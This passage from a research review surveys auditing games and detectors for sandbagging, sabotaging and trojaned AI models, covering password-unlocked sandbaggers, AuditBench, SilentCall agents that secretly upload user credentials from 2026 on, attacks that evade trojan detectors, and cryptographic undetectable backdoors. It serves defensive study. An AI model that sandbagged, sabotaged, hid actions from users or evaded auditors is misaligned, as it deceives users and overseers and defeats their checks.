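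The sandbaggers worked like trojans in reverse, doing badly by default until a password restored their full ability. To confirm that the ability was still there, the organisers required each sandbagger to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password than without it on at least one test. A harmless model could score no more than five points below the public model it came from.

The blue team received the models' weights and test transcripts, but no information about their training. Its members had to report any leak, and they were not allowed to try to work out which public model a suspect came from. They were also not allowed to compare suspects with one another, because the game was meant to resemble an evaluation of a single model. They had one trusted model for comparison, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The red team could not train its models against detectors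 that read internal activity, but it could plant behaviours it expected to confuse them.

The teams began with a trial game, in which the blue team had 40 person-hours. The three harmless models were unmodified public ones. The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers, was moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. One sandbagger was trained on answers from a model told to make plausible mistakes, and some of its errors were plainly deliberate, such as subtracting 1 from a variable for no reason.

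For the final game, the red team trained both sandbaggers to imitate the small Llama model, so that their mistakes matched those of a real weaker model. It also planted harmless distractor behaviours. Baobab overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions. Oak, a sandbagger, did the same, so these habits did not indicate whether a model was sandbagging. Maple switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. Yew was a copy of the blue team's own trusted model, padded with layers that do nothing to make it look larger.

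The blue team had 240 person-hours and was allowed to train the models only after the first 160. The table shows the team's estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Before training was allowed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with double negatives | 92% | 92% |
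| Maple | Harmless, with language switching | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, padded copy of the trusted model | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It would have got three right by calling every model harmless. After the first phase it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Its one correct answer, Oak, was partly based on a mistake, because the team was most confident that Oak was sandbagging on a reasoning test, and Oak was not sandbagging on that test. The team probably exaggerated its probabilities, since it could win only by giving every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every harmless model at most 50%.

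Reading transcripts had worked in the trial game, but this time it misled the team. They found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts. Baobab scored 49.9% on a set of hard science questions, and an AI agent that analysed the transcripts treated a score so close to 50% as a possible sign that the model had calibrated it deliberately. Changing the prompt was no more reliable. The team tried worked examples, various instructions and Bible verses, expecting sandbaggers to improve more than harmless models, but Cedar improved less than Yew.

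Probes for deception were arguably the best method in the first phase. Their scores on Cedar were clearly higher than normal across many tests. But double negatives also raised their scores. The team found no way to correct for this and did not trust the probes enough to act on their results for Cedar.

In the second phase, the team fine-tuned a suspect model on a single correct solution written by a stronger model, then measured how much the suspect improved. One example should teach a harmless model little, but it may be enough to make a sandbagger use an ability it already has. Cedar improved sharply on the tests it had been failing on purpose. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges, where the researchers later measured a gain of about 35 points. Harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions, so the team continued to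 suspect it.

Training on one test and measuring the effect on others helped with Cedar but showed almost nothing for Oak, which sandbagged very selectively. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not help. After the game, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders and added noise to the weights, but found no strong evidence that either method would have changed the result.

Training on a single example restored the full performance of both sandbaggers on every test where they had underperformed. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models this way before testing them for dangerous skills. Developers can do this without knowing which models are sandbagging.

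### AI agents as auditors

Taylor and colleagues could not estimate how often their blue team would win, because the same people cannot repeat a blind audit once they know the answers. An AI agent can repeat one many times because it can start each attempt with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. It found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models.

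AuditBench uses such an agent to compare auditing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours have a narrow trigger, as trojans do. One model gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally. Others, such as flattery, appear in many ordinary conversations. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

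The auditor is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can chat with the suspect model and has at most one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it lists ten guesses about the unknown behaviour, and the audit succeeds if any of them is right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of suspect model and tool.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
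| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the suspect towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the suspect continues a piece of raw text outside the chat format. In prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the suspect's answer. The helper model writes many varied inputs for a tool, runs them all and returns the results. Without the helper, the agent often neglected its tools. It never used text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it.

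User persona sampling with a helper exposed the model that favours Anthropic's researchers in 14 or 15 of 16 audits on two of its four versions. When the model wrote the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then checked how the model treated people from different companies. Ordinary chat rarely uncovered the favouritism, and none of the tools that examine a model's internals helped.

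Those internal tools sometimes helped elsewhere. In one version of a model that is sceptical of AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the number of successful audits from 1 to 8 out of 16, but 15 succeeded using prefilling with a helper. Overall, sparse autoencoders provided little benefit.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool can produce relevant evidence without improving the agent's results. One audited model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. Steering models towards honesty harmed the audits, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent investigated those faults.

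The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the suspect models. Across the tools, the agent succeeded in an average of 51.3% of audits on the easiest group, which was trained on documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which was trained on conversations and more strongly trained against admitting its behaviour. In the hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of 12 tools than with plain chat.

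Under this scoring, anyone with the list of the benchmark's 14 behaviours could name ten at random and succeed 71% of the time without examining the model, which is better than the best tool did. The list is public, so future agents may have seen it in their training data.

### A person working with an agent

A person can find useful evidence in an AI agent's results even when the agent overlooks it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent tested all five in about 2,100 conversations. Sam Bowman, who audits new Claude models before their release, then had two hours to examine the results and classified all five models correctly.

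The agent's own summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Transcripts from the other two included clear sabotage and even stated intentions to commit it, and the agent had usually flagged those transcripts individually. But all five models misbehaved in various ways, so the averages obscured this evidence. Bowman found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

Five correct answers are encouraging, although guessing would produce them one time in 32. The saboteurs were also easy to catch, because the researchers had not trained them to hide what they were doing. Their sabotage extended to some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice it.

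Similarly, people could use sparse autoencoders to recover the objective in the game run by Marks and colleagues, but the autoencoders hardly helped the agent in AuditBench. The audited models and the auditors both differed, so it is hard to know which explains the different results.

### Knowing that something is there

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and wrong guesses are not penalised, so the success rates do not measure how often the agent would report a planted behaviour in a clean model. An auditor who knows that a behaviour was planted can keep searching until something turns up. A developer checking a new model does not know whether it has one, and needs an auditor that can also conclude that it does not.

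Telling the auditor that the model may be clean is a partial remedy. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tells an AI auditor that the suspect "may have had" a behaviour planted in it, and allows the auditor to answer that there is none. But it also tells the auditor to commit to the most likely behaviour even if the evidence is weak, which makes an accusation more likely.

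An experiment by Lamerton and Roger shows that clean models provide a better check. They trained models of three sizes to encourage violence or sabotage that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that favoured that politician. The models did this in about 70% of suitable conversations. They then tried five simple auditing techniques, varying how much the auditor knew. None exposed the behaviour when the auditor did not know who the politician was, even if the auditor knew what kind of user would trigger it. When the auditor knew the name, direct questions exposed the behaviour 10% to 17% of the time.

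When the auditor knew everything, an automated agent got the smallest trained model to show the behaviour in 40% of their conversations. This does not establish a successful detection, because the same test produced similar-looking answers in 70% of conversations with the untrained version.

Clean models are a weak test if they are much better behaved than the poisoned ones. Treutlein and colleagues found that scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released Claude models. Distractor behaviours make harmless models look odd too. They also stop a blue team from winning just by noticing that someone has fine-tuned a model.

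The blue team in the sandbagging game raised no false alarms in the trial and three in the final. Distractors probably explain part of the increase, but the red team had also made the sandbaggers harder to catch. The blue team suspected Yew, which had no distractor behaviour, because they expected such a large model to do better.

An audit can also fail because of how researchers made the model being audited. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes a check of 13 smaller AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed. If an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, the reason may be that the model barely has the behaviour.

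In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that planting a behaviour can damage a model in ways that change how well an interpretability tool works on it. They compared two models that each showed the same planted habit 71% of the time. One still chatted normally, while the other repeated itself. They examined both with the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, and words related to the habit appeared more often in the undamaged model. Across 19 models, the logit lens generally worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge. Tests on badly damaged models could therefore greatly underestimate how useful a tool is.

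Their remedy is to mix the weights of the trained model with those of the original:

*W* = (1 − *q*) *W*(original) + *q* *W*(trained).

The planted behaviour is at full strength when *q* = 1 and absent when *q* = 0. A value in between can preserve most of the behaviour while repairing some of the damage. This makes the test models more realistic, but the behaviour was still planted through narrow training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether tools that help in auditing games would help as much with behaviours that arise naturally.

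## Why detectors fail on trojans they were not built for

An automatic detector applies what its builders learned from earlier trojans and, unlike an auditor, can't change tactics when a model turns out to be unusual. To measure how well those lessons carry over, TrojAI's test team ran the detectors submitted to each of the programme's second, third and fourth rounds on the models from the other two. All three rounds used classifiers of artificial traffic signs, but with different triggers and training.

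### Detectors fitted to one round

Reese and colleagues report that many detectors did much worse outside their own round. UC San Diego's third-round detectors did well on third-round models but poorly on those from the second and fourth rounds. SRI's fourth-round detectors did well on fourth-round models but not on second- or third-round ones. Purdue's detectors improved over time, and by the fourth round some of them also did well on second-round models and reasonably well on third-round ones.

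Reese and colleagues count this improvement as a success for the programme. But Purdue had already worked on the earlier rounds, so those models were not new to the team. Running a detector on a later round is a better test of unfamiliar trojans, and none of the detectors Reese and colleagues describe did well on that test.

The test team also looked for overfitting within the fourth round by comparing scores on the training, test and holdout models. Purdue's first submission did poorly. The next three did very well on the training models but poorly on the other two sets, so they had mostly overfit the training models. The fifth did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets, and it passed the round's threshold. Test scores were not clearly better than holdout scores, so the team found no sign that anyone had overfit the test set through repeated submissions.

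A detector's score on a holdout set made the same way as the test set is therefore weak evidence that it will catch new trojans. Detectors that did equally well on test and holdout models could still fail on models from the next round.

The two rounds with object detectors show the same problem. The first round had two architectures and one dataset, which favoured trojan detectors trained on example models. The second had several architectures and datasets. Logistic regression on the weights tied for the best score in the first round but fell to near chance in the second, while ODSCAN, which reconstructs triggers, did almost as well as before.

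Reese and colleagues also analysed which properties of a model affect detectors most. Many detectors coped with new architectures and datasets, though not all did, as the object detection rounds show. They were extremely sensitive to other properties, including the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data, the model's accuracy and the trigger's characteristics. A poisoner who trains the model chooses nearly all of these.

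Some detectors do work on trojans they were not built for. When the organisers revised a language model round, BAIT scored 100% on its first attempt without tuning. BAIT does not train on example models, and its assumption of a fixed payload presumably still held.

### Moving to another kind of model

TrojAI's teams could usually keep a detector's general idea when they moved from images to text or malware, but they had to rebuild much of the rest. For example, PICCOLO, Purdue's trigger inversion method for text classifiers, represents an unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, so that a search can adjust the word gradually. It also uses matrix multiplications in place of the step that splits text into tokens, so that gradients can pass through.

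The search then gives a list of likely trigger words, but inserting them often fails to produce the payload. PICCOLO's second stage therefore checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any one of these words. PICCOLO had an AUROC of about 90% on 3,839 models, most of them from three TrojAI text rounds.

Methods designed for text classifiers then struggled with large language models. Purdue's DBS had beaten four rival methods on text classifiers. The same team compared its BAIT detector with DBS, GCG and three other search methods on 125 language models. BAIT had an average AUROC of 98%, and the other five averaged 61%. The team adapted the rival methods itself, so specialists might have got better results from some of them. This is less of a concern for DBS, which the team had also written.

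Scanners for image classifiers did about as badly on object detectors. Researchers at Purdue adapted six of these scanners and tested them on 594 models, 304 of which were clean. Their accuracy was 61%, compared with 51% for calling every model clean and 94% for ODSCAN.

Another type of detector measures how much each part of an input contributes to the model's answer. It had an AUROC of up to 99% on classifiers of malicious PDF files, where a trigger's contribution is unusually large. Reese and colleagues warn that it may not work on object detectors, because triggers there usually do not stand out this way.

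### How strongly the trojan was planted

Most tests use trojans that work nearly every time, because the organisers discard less reliable ones. A real attacker might accept a trojan that works one time in five if thousands of people use the model. Such a trojan may need fewer poisoned examples and leave a weaker trace in the model.

TrojAI's test team used discarded models to test whether weak trojans are harder to detect. For question-answering models, the organisers measured a trojan's strength by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model's answers to triggered questions are closer to those the attacker wanted. Models in the official round had to score above 0.75. The discarded ones mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none exceeded 0.6. The team ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on the discarded models, and the median loss in AUROC was less than five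 percentage points.

The result was different for large language models. The official round required every trigger to work more than 95% of the time, and the team found 12 discarded models in which every trigger fell short of that threshold. The four best detectors had all scored 100% in the official round, but their scores on these weaker trojans varied widely, and the worst was close to chance.

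Twelve models are too few to show how large the effect is, and a trojan could fall below 95% by a little or a lot. But the two experiments together suggest that a detector's score on strong trojans does not reliably predict its score on weak ones.

Hughes and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yan and others, which found that detection depends heavily on how intensively the model was poisoned. They add that current benchmarks do not address this. Their benchmark, ToxScreen, includes models trained with 1%, 5% or 10% of examples poisoned, but most are at 10%.

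Attack success rate can also be a misleading guide to what makes a trojan detectable. In TrojAI's experiment with probes on 40 language models, the probes did better on trojans with higher attack success rates, with a correlation of 0.82. But most of this correlation came from the position of the payload. The correlation was 0.48 among trojans with the payload immediately after the trigger, and −0.20 among the others. A test that varied only the attack success rate would have missed the payload's position, which mattered more.

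### Spare capacity

The weight analysis results fit Reese and colleagues' view that large networks with simple tasks have more room to hide a trojan, but other differences between the models could also explain them.

TrojAI researchers also tried to measure directly how much of its capacity a network uses. They worked with tiny networks that sort points on a plane into two colours, with six hidden layers of eight neurons each. For any point, each neuron counts as on or off, so a layer has 2⁸, or 256, possible states. The researchers expected a trojaned network to use more of these states because it has more to store.

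Let *q*ᵢ be the share of a class's points that put the layer in state *i*, *m* the number of classes and *n* the number of possible states. The layer's inefficiency for that class is

Σ *q*ᵢ log₂ *q*ᵢ − log₂(*m*/*n*).

With two classes and 256 states, the second part adds 7. If the points are spread evenly over 16 states, the first part is −4, so the inefficiency is 3. If a trojan spreads them evenly over 32 states, the inefficiency falls to 2.

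Retraining a clean network from a new random start typically changed this measure by up to about 0.46. Three of the trojans changed it by at least 0.45 for one colour and 0.70 for the other, so they only just stood out. When the points formed a spiral, which is harder to learn, the changes were as small as 0.035 and could not be distinguished from the ordinary variation caused by retraining.

This complicates the idea that spare capacity hides trojans, because the spiral presumably left the network with less of it. The spiral trojan also affected both colours and four separate regions, so the harder task may not be the reason. The researchers applied a related measure to four full-sized sign classifiers and found values that appeared only in the three poisoned ones, but one clean classifier is not enough to show what is normal. They did not measure how detection accuracy changes with capacity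 in any of these experiments.

### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Clean networks also pick up shortcuts from their training data. If most photographs of cows show grass, a network may rely on the grass to recognize cows. Reese and colleagues call such a shortcut a natural trojan when someone could exploit it as they would a planted one. Their example is a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. Someone could then disguise a military base by building a pitch on it.

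To find candidates, TrojAI's test team took each team's best submission in the first 12 rounds and listed the clean models that at least half of the teams had misjudged. The list included 126 of the 1,730 clean test models, or 7%. The share was between 4% and 14% in nine of the rounds and between 1% and 3% in the other three.

Unrelated mistakes would rarely coincide this often. If ten teams each flagged 10% of clean models at random, at least five teams would flag the same model for about one clean model in 600. If each flagged 20%, the rate would be about one in 30. This comparison is rough because real error rates differed between teams and rounds, but it suggests that something about these models misled several detectors in the same way.

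The test team then compared the candidates' training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of clean models of the same size. Candidates tended to have had stronger adversarial training, which trains a model to resist small hostile changes to its input. In some rounds, many also shared a dataset. In the first sentiment round, for example, half had been trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets. These patterns did not appear in every round, and some may be coincidences. In the fourth round, only one setting passed the team's 95% threshold, and about one in 20 irrelevant settings would be expected to pass by chance.

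A shared false alarm does not prove that a model has an exploitable weakness, so the team searched directly for patches that would make the round 11 sign classifiers give a wrong label. They tried three patch sizes, on the sign and in the background, and ran each search five times. Large patches worked well on both clean and poisoned models, partly because a large enough patch acts as the main sign in the picture.

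The small patches on the sign were the most informative because they resembled TrojAI's triggers. On poisoned models, the search sometimes rediscovered a planted trigger. After the team set aside patches that shared a label with a planted trigger, clean and poisoned models looked much the same. None of the remaining small patches worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. A black patch or random noise of the same size usually did much less than an optimised patch, so just covering part of the sign did not explain the effect.

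Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses did not distort the programme's scores. The experiment supports this for round 11, but only one of that round's 108 clean models had misled half of the teams. The experiment cannot explain the false alarms in rounds where at least 10% of the clean models misled half of the teams. There is no comparable count for language models, because all the trojans in TrojAI's study of them were planted.

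Another experiment looked for natural weaknesses in a classifier of satellite photographs with about 60 categories, such as hospitals and airports. The researchers split the photographs of each category by location, month, hour or cloud cover and compared the error rates of the two groups. If the groups have *n* and *n*′ photographs and error rates *p* and *p*′, and *p*\* is the error rate for both groups together, then

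*z* = (*p* − *p*′) / √(*p*\*(1 − *p*\*)(1/*n* + 1/*n*′)).

For military facilities, *z* was −14.3 when the researchers compared photographs taken between 8:00 and 9:00 with all the others. They tried many time windows and kept the most extreme result, but even then chance would almost never produce such a value. However, *z* does not measure the size of the difference, because it also depends on the number of photographs. Error rates of 45% and 30% give a *z* of 2.2 with 100 photographs in each group and 6.9 with 1,000. The method also assumes that the hour is unrelated to the other attributes. If the early photographs mostly came from a few countries, the location could be the real cause.

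A buyer may not care whether anyone planted a weakness. If a patch reliably makes a clean classifier misread stop signs, a detector that flags the patch has found a real defect, and the report should not count as a false positive. Reese and colleagues likewise suggest that some trojan detectors can help developers find and fix safety flaws.

This defence works only when the detector has found a weakness, which a user can check if the detector produces a patch or phrase. It is much weaker for a detector that gives only a score. The models commonly misjudged in TrojAI tended to have had more adversarial training, which is supposed to make them sturdier, so some of the alarms may have been raised on the better models. Someone investigating a supplier for sabotage still needs to know whether the weakness was deliberate.

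### Triggers that are circumstances

Some triggers are circumstances, like the date in some of the sleeper agents, and the payload may not appear in the model's answer.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studied both complications in agents, language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to software tools. The poisoned agents behave normally until the system date is 2026. Once it is, they still do what the user asks but also issue a command that uploads the user's credentials. Their replies mention only the requested work, so someone reading them sees nothing wrong.

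The six poisoned agents issued the hidden command on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and none of their replies mentioned it at the normal setting. The original model, when given the same command and its result, mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time, so the poisoned agents had learned to leave it out.

Pallakonda and colleagues tested four ways to detect these agents.

| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
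|---|---|---|
| Checking each command before it runs | The agent's commands and conversations | Caught every hidden command and flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones |
| Sampling with high randomness | The weights and a way to recognise the command | Hidden command on 2.1% to 4.1% of untriggered prompts, and never from clean agents |
| Measuring changes in the weights | The original model and a clean agent trained the same way | Poisoned agents had changed 1.5 and 2.2 times as much as clean ones |
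| Safety and factuality benchmarks | A clean agent trained the same way | No reliable difference |

The command checker has two stages. A small classifier rates each command in about four milliseconds, and a language model then checks the most suspicious ones against the surrounding conversation to determine whether the user's request justifies them. The classifier alone caught every hidden command but also flagged 16% of legitimate ones. Adding the language model reduced this to 1.73%. An agent that issues 500 commands a day would still trigger about nine false alarms daily.

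The classifier detected the hidden command every time, which is encouraging because the command was not in its training data. But every malicious command in the test was the same upload, so the result shows only that the classifier detects this upload in many different conversations. It might miss a less conspicuous command.

Sampling with high randomness works because it weakens the link between trigger and payload, so the hidden command occasionally appears without the right date. The researchers recognised the command by searching for text they already knew. A defender would not know that text and would need another way to spot the command, but the researchers did not test one.

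Detecting a trojan by comparing weights requires a clean model that closely matches the suspect one. The larger clean agent's weights had changed about four times as much as the smaller poisoned agent's, so a single threshold would not work for both sizes. The researchers trained a clean agent for comparison on the same conversations without the poisoned half. An outside defender would rarely have that data, and a dishonest publisher could misreport how it trained the model.

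The benchmarks failed to detect the trojans because they average over ordinary behaviour. On TruthfulQA, the larger poisoned agent scored within 0.3 points of the clean one. Hughes and colleagues had found differences of up to 10% on the same test in their own poisoned models, so a change in score that reveals some trojans may be absent in others.

A tester who thought of changing the date would have found this trojan immediately. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that the trigger could equally be a region, an account or a topic, and that no tester can try every combination. They propose an evaluation that varies the context, the available tools and the randomness, and searches harder wherever the agent's behaviour starts to change, but how to build one is still an open problem. Checking commands avoids the search for the trigger, because the agent has to issue the command to do any harm.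 However, it protects a system only while it is in use and cannot show beforehand that a model is free of trojans.

### Attackers who know the detector

Publishing a detector also lets attackers learn what to avoid. An attacker who can run it on a poisoned model can keep changing the model until the detector no longer flags it. In small-scale tests of the method that reads triggers from weights, training against the method's score defeated it in all eight models.

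Trigger inversion has a similar vulnerability. A TrojAI team found that a poisoned model's output often changes slowly around triggered inputs, which helps a gradient search approach the trigger. The team then built GRASP, an attack that removes this advantage. It evaded gradient-based detectors without disabling the trojan or making it more vulnerable to other defences. Reese and colleagues write that purely empirical defences lead to a cycle in which attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other.

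They therefore recommend several layers of protection, including sourcing data carefully, checking where a model came from, filtering inputs and monitoring the model in use. Pallakonda and colleagues similarly want model-sharing sites to audit weights and users to check what their agents do. An attacker then has to evade every layer with the same model, including some they cannot run in advance.

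The benefit of combining detectors depends on whether they miss different trojans. If two detectors each miss 20% and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 4%. If they miss the same trojans, the second detector catches nothing new. Their false alarms also add up, so two detectors that each flag 5% of clean models may flag nearly 10% between them.

In TrojAI, combining detectors improved scores on the test models, but results on the holdout models varied. Combinations from several teams did better than combinations from one team, which suggests that different approaches make different mistakes. However, the clean models that misled half of the teams show that separately built detectors also make some of the same mistakes.

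### Testing on unknown trojans

To test detectors on unknown trojans, the organisers have to keep whole types of trigger out of the models used to train the detectors. Testing on new polygon triggers is not enough if the detector has already learned from other polygons. The organisers could, for example, train detectors on patches and phrases and test them on styles, dates and hidden actions. They should also report each type separately. A detector that scores 95% on four types and 50% on a fifth averages 86%, even though it does no better than chance on the fifth.

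Training methods also need to vary for both clean and poisoned models, because otherwise a detector can succeed by recognising the organisers' usual settings. The clean models should include some with strong adversarial training and some with known natural weaknesses. When a detector reports a weakness in a clean model, the organisers should check whether it works before they count the report as a false alarm. The poisoned models should include trojans that work only some of the time, which TrojAI discarded from its official rounds.

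An attacker should be able to study the detector and train new models against it. The organisers would then measure how often the detector still works and how much the attacker's changes weakened the trojan or the model's ordinary performance. The defender should also be able to respond, since new detectors in the final round of the 2022 challenge found trojans that had evaded the established ones. Both sides need a fixed budget of time and computing power, because otherwise the result may depend mainly on which side stopped last.

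## What can be proved about undetectable backdoors

Tests can show that a trojan escapes every existing detector, but a new one may still catch it, as happened in the 2022 challenge. A proof could also cover detectors that nobody has invented yet. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first proofs of this kind, using methods from cryptography.

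### What "undetectable" means

Suppose an honest trainer and an attacker both produce networks for the same task. Training involves random choices, so each of them could produce many different networks. A tester receives one network, without knowing who made it, and has to call it clean or poisoned. The tester's advantage is

advantage = |share of poisoned networks flagged − share of clean networks flagged|.

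A test that flags 88% of poisoned networks and 5% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.83, the difference between the two rates. A trojan is undetectable if every efficient test has an advantage close to zero. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. If a detector's advantage is at most 0.01 at every threshold, its AUROC cannot exceed 51%.

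The definition of "undetectable" depends on what the tester can see. A trojan may be undetectable to someone who can only submit inputs and read the outputs, but detectable to someone who can also read the weights.

Whether a backdoor is undetectable also depends on how much computing the tester can do. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every efficient test fails, though a test with unlimited time might succeed. If the attacker's networks are distributed almost exactly like the honest trainer's, the backdoor is statistically undetectable, and even unlimited time does not help.

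### Triggers that work like signatures

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, and to sell this service to applicants.

A digital signature scheme makes this possible. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot forge one. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's answer. To get an application approved, the company signs the message part with its secret key and writes the result into the digits that the checker reads as the signature.

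A tester who can only submit applications would have to forge a signature to see any difference between the backdoored classifier and the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Seeing some triggered applications does not help a tester produce others, because each signature is valid for only one message.

A tester who can read the weights may notice the checker, since Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. The tester would then know the classifier has a trojan but still could not produce a trigger.

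### Hiding a trojan in the weights

A second construction hides the trojan even from someone who reads the weights, but it works only in networks with one hidden layer. The weights of that layer are random numbers that stay fixed, and training sets only the output weights. For an input *x*, the answer is the sign of

Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)),

where *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the random numbers and *w*ᵢ are the output weights.

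The attacker draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern along a secret direction. Adding a small secret vector to any input then reverses the sign of every cosine. If the terms of the sum were 0.6, −0.1 and 0.3, they become −0.6, 0.1 and −0.3, so the total changes from 0.8 to −0.8 and the network gives the opposite answer.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a tester who could tell these numbers from ordinary random ones could also solve lattice problems, which are the basis of much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. They built a similar trojan for networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. The proof for this trojan assumes that it is hard to solve sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether random data vary slightly more along a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

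In both versions, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. A customer could choose the training data and the training program, verify that the company had used both, and still receive a trojan. To prevent this, the customer would also have to supply the random numbers or verify where they came from.

The secret vector is the same for every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and reuse the difference. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the trojan can survive further training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a more basic weakness in the cosine version, which is that someone without the secret can efficiently find inputs that fool the network even more effectively, so the trojan gives its owner no special power.

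### Extensions to deep networks

Bogdanov and colleagues extended the theory to deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix *A* with normally distributed entries, which turns *n* input numbers into a smaller number, *m*.
- The remaining layers can stretch or shrink distances only by a limited factor.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels.

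The attacker chooses a secret vector *z* of 1s and −1s, then draws each row of *A* so that its dot product with *z* is close to 0. If *z* is (1, −1, 1), for example, the row (0.5, 1.2, 0.7) gives 0.5 − 1.2 + 0.7 = 0. Adding *z* to an input *x* then hardly changes the first layer's output, so the network produces almost the same result for *x* and *x* + *z*.

Here the attacker can alter an input without the network responding to the change, whereas the yellow square makes a network change its answer. In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, a network placed a picture of an ankle boot and its altered version much closer together than two ordinary pictures of ankle boots.

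The trojan is statistically undetectable because clean matrices also have vectors like the one the attacker planted. Even if an unlimited search found one, that would not show that anyone had planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that, if lattice problems are hard, nobody can find such a vector efficiently from the matrix alone. The attacker knows one only because they chose it first.

The two kinds of matrix are not distributed exactly alike. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the best possible test has an advantage of about √(*m*/*n*), and Bogdanov and colleagues describe an efficient test that comes close to this limit. The advantage is about 0.1 if the first layer reduces *n* = 10,000 numbers to *m* = 100, and about 0.01 if it reduces a million numbers to 100. The guarantee is therefore strong only for networks that compress their input very heavily in the first layer.

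Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, worked with ordinary pre-trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. They alter only the fully connected layers at the end. For some of the neurons in these layers, they change the list of incoming weights from *w* to

*w* + η + ξ*s*.

Here η is random noise, *s* is a secret direction with only a few non-zero entries, and ξ is a random strength. They also compute a small change to the image that produces a signal along *s*. The altered layers pass this signal on until it raises the score of the target class. Choudhary and colleagues proved that distinguishing these weights from *w* + η is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

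The proof thus compares the poisoned classifier with a clean one that also has added noise, not with the classifier as originally trained. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this comparison is fair because the noise hardly affects the answers and a sound detector should not flag a harmless classifier. In their experiments, the noisy and original classifiers agreed on 97.2% to 99.97% of images. But publishers have little reason to add noise to a finished classifier, so a detector that flagged the noise might catch the trojan and raise few false alarms in practice. Anyone with the original weights could also compare them with the published weights and see that these layers had changed.

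The theorem describes what happens as the layers grow wider, but does not give the width required. In the experiments, Neural Cleanse and two other detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12. However, poisoned ResNet-18 classifiers scored 78.3% on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 86.8% for noisy clean classifiers. The standard deviations between runs were 4.3 and 0.6 points, so a tester who knew what accuracy to expect could have caught most of the poisoned classifiers. On the same images, the vision transformer lost only 0.2 points of accuracy, and its trojan worked 99.6% of the time.

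For language models, Kalavasis and others built an undetectable trojan using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that do the same thing. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the method is far too slow for practical use, and that the clean models the trojaned ones are compared with must also contain scrambled circuits.

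### Catching the trigger when someone uses it

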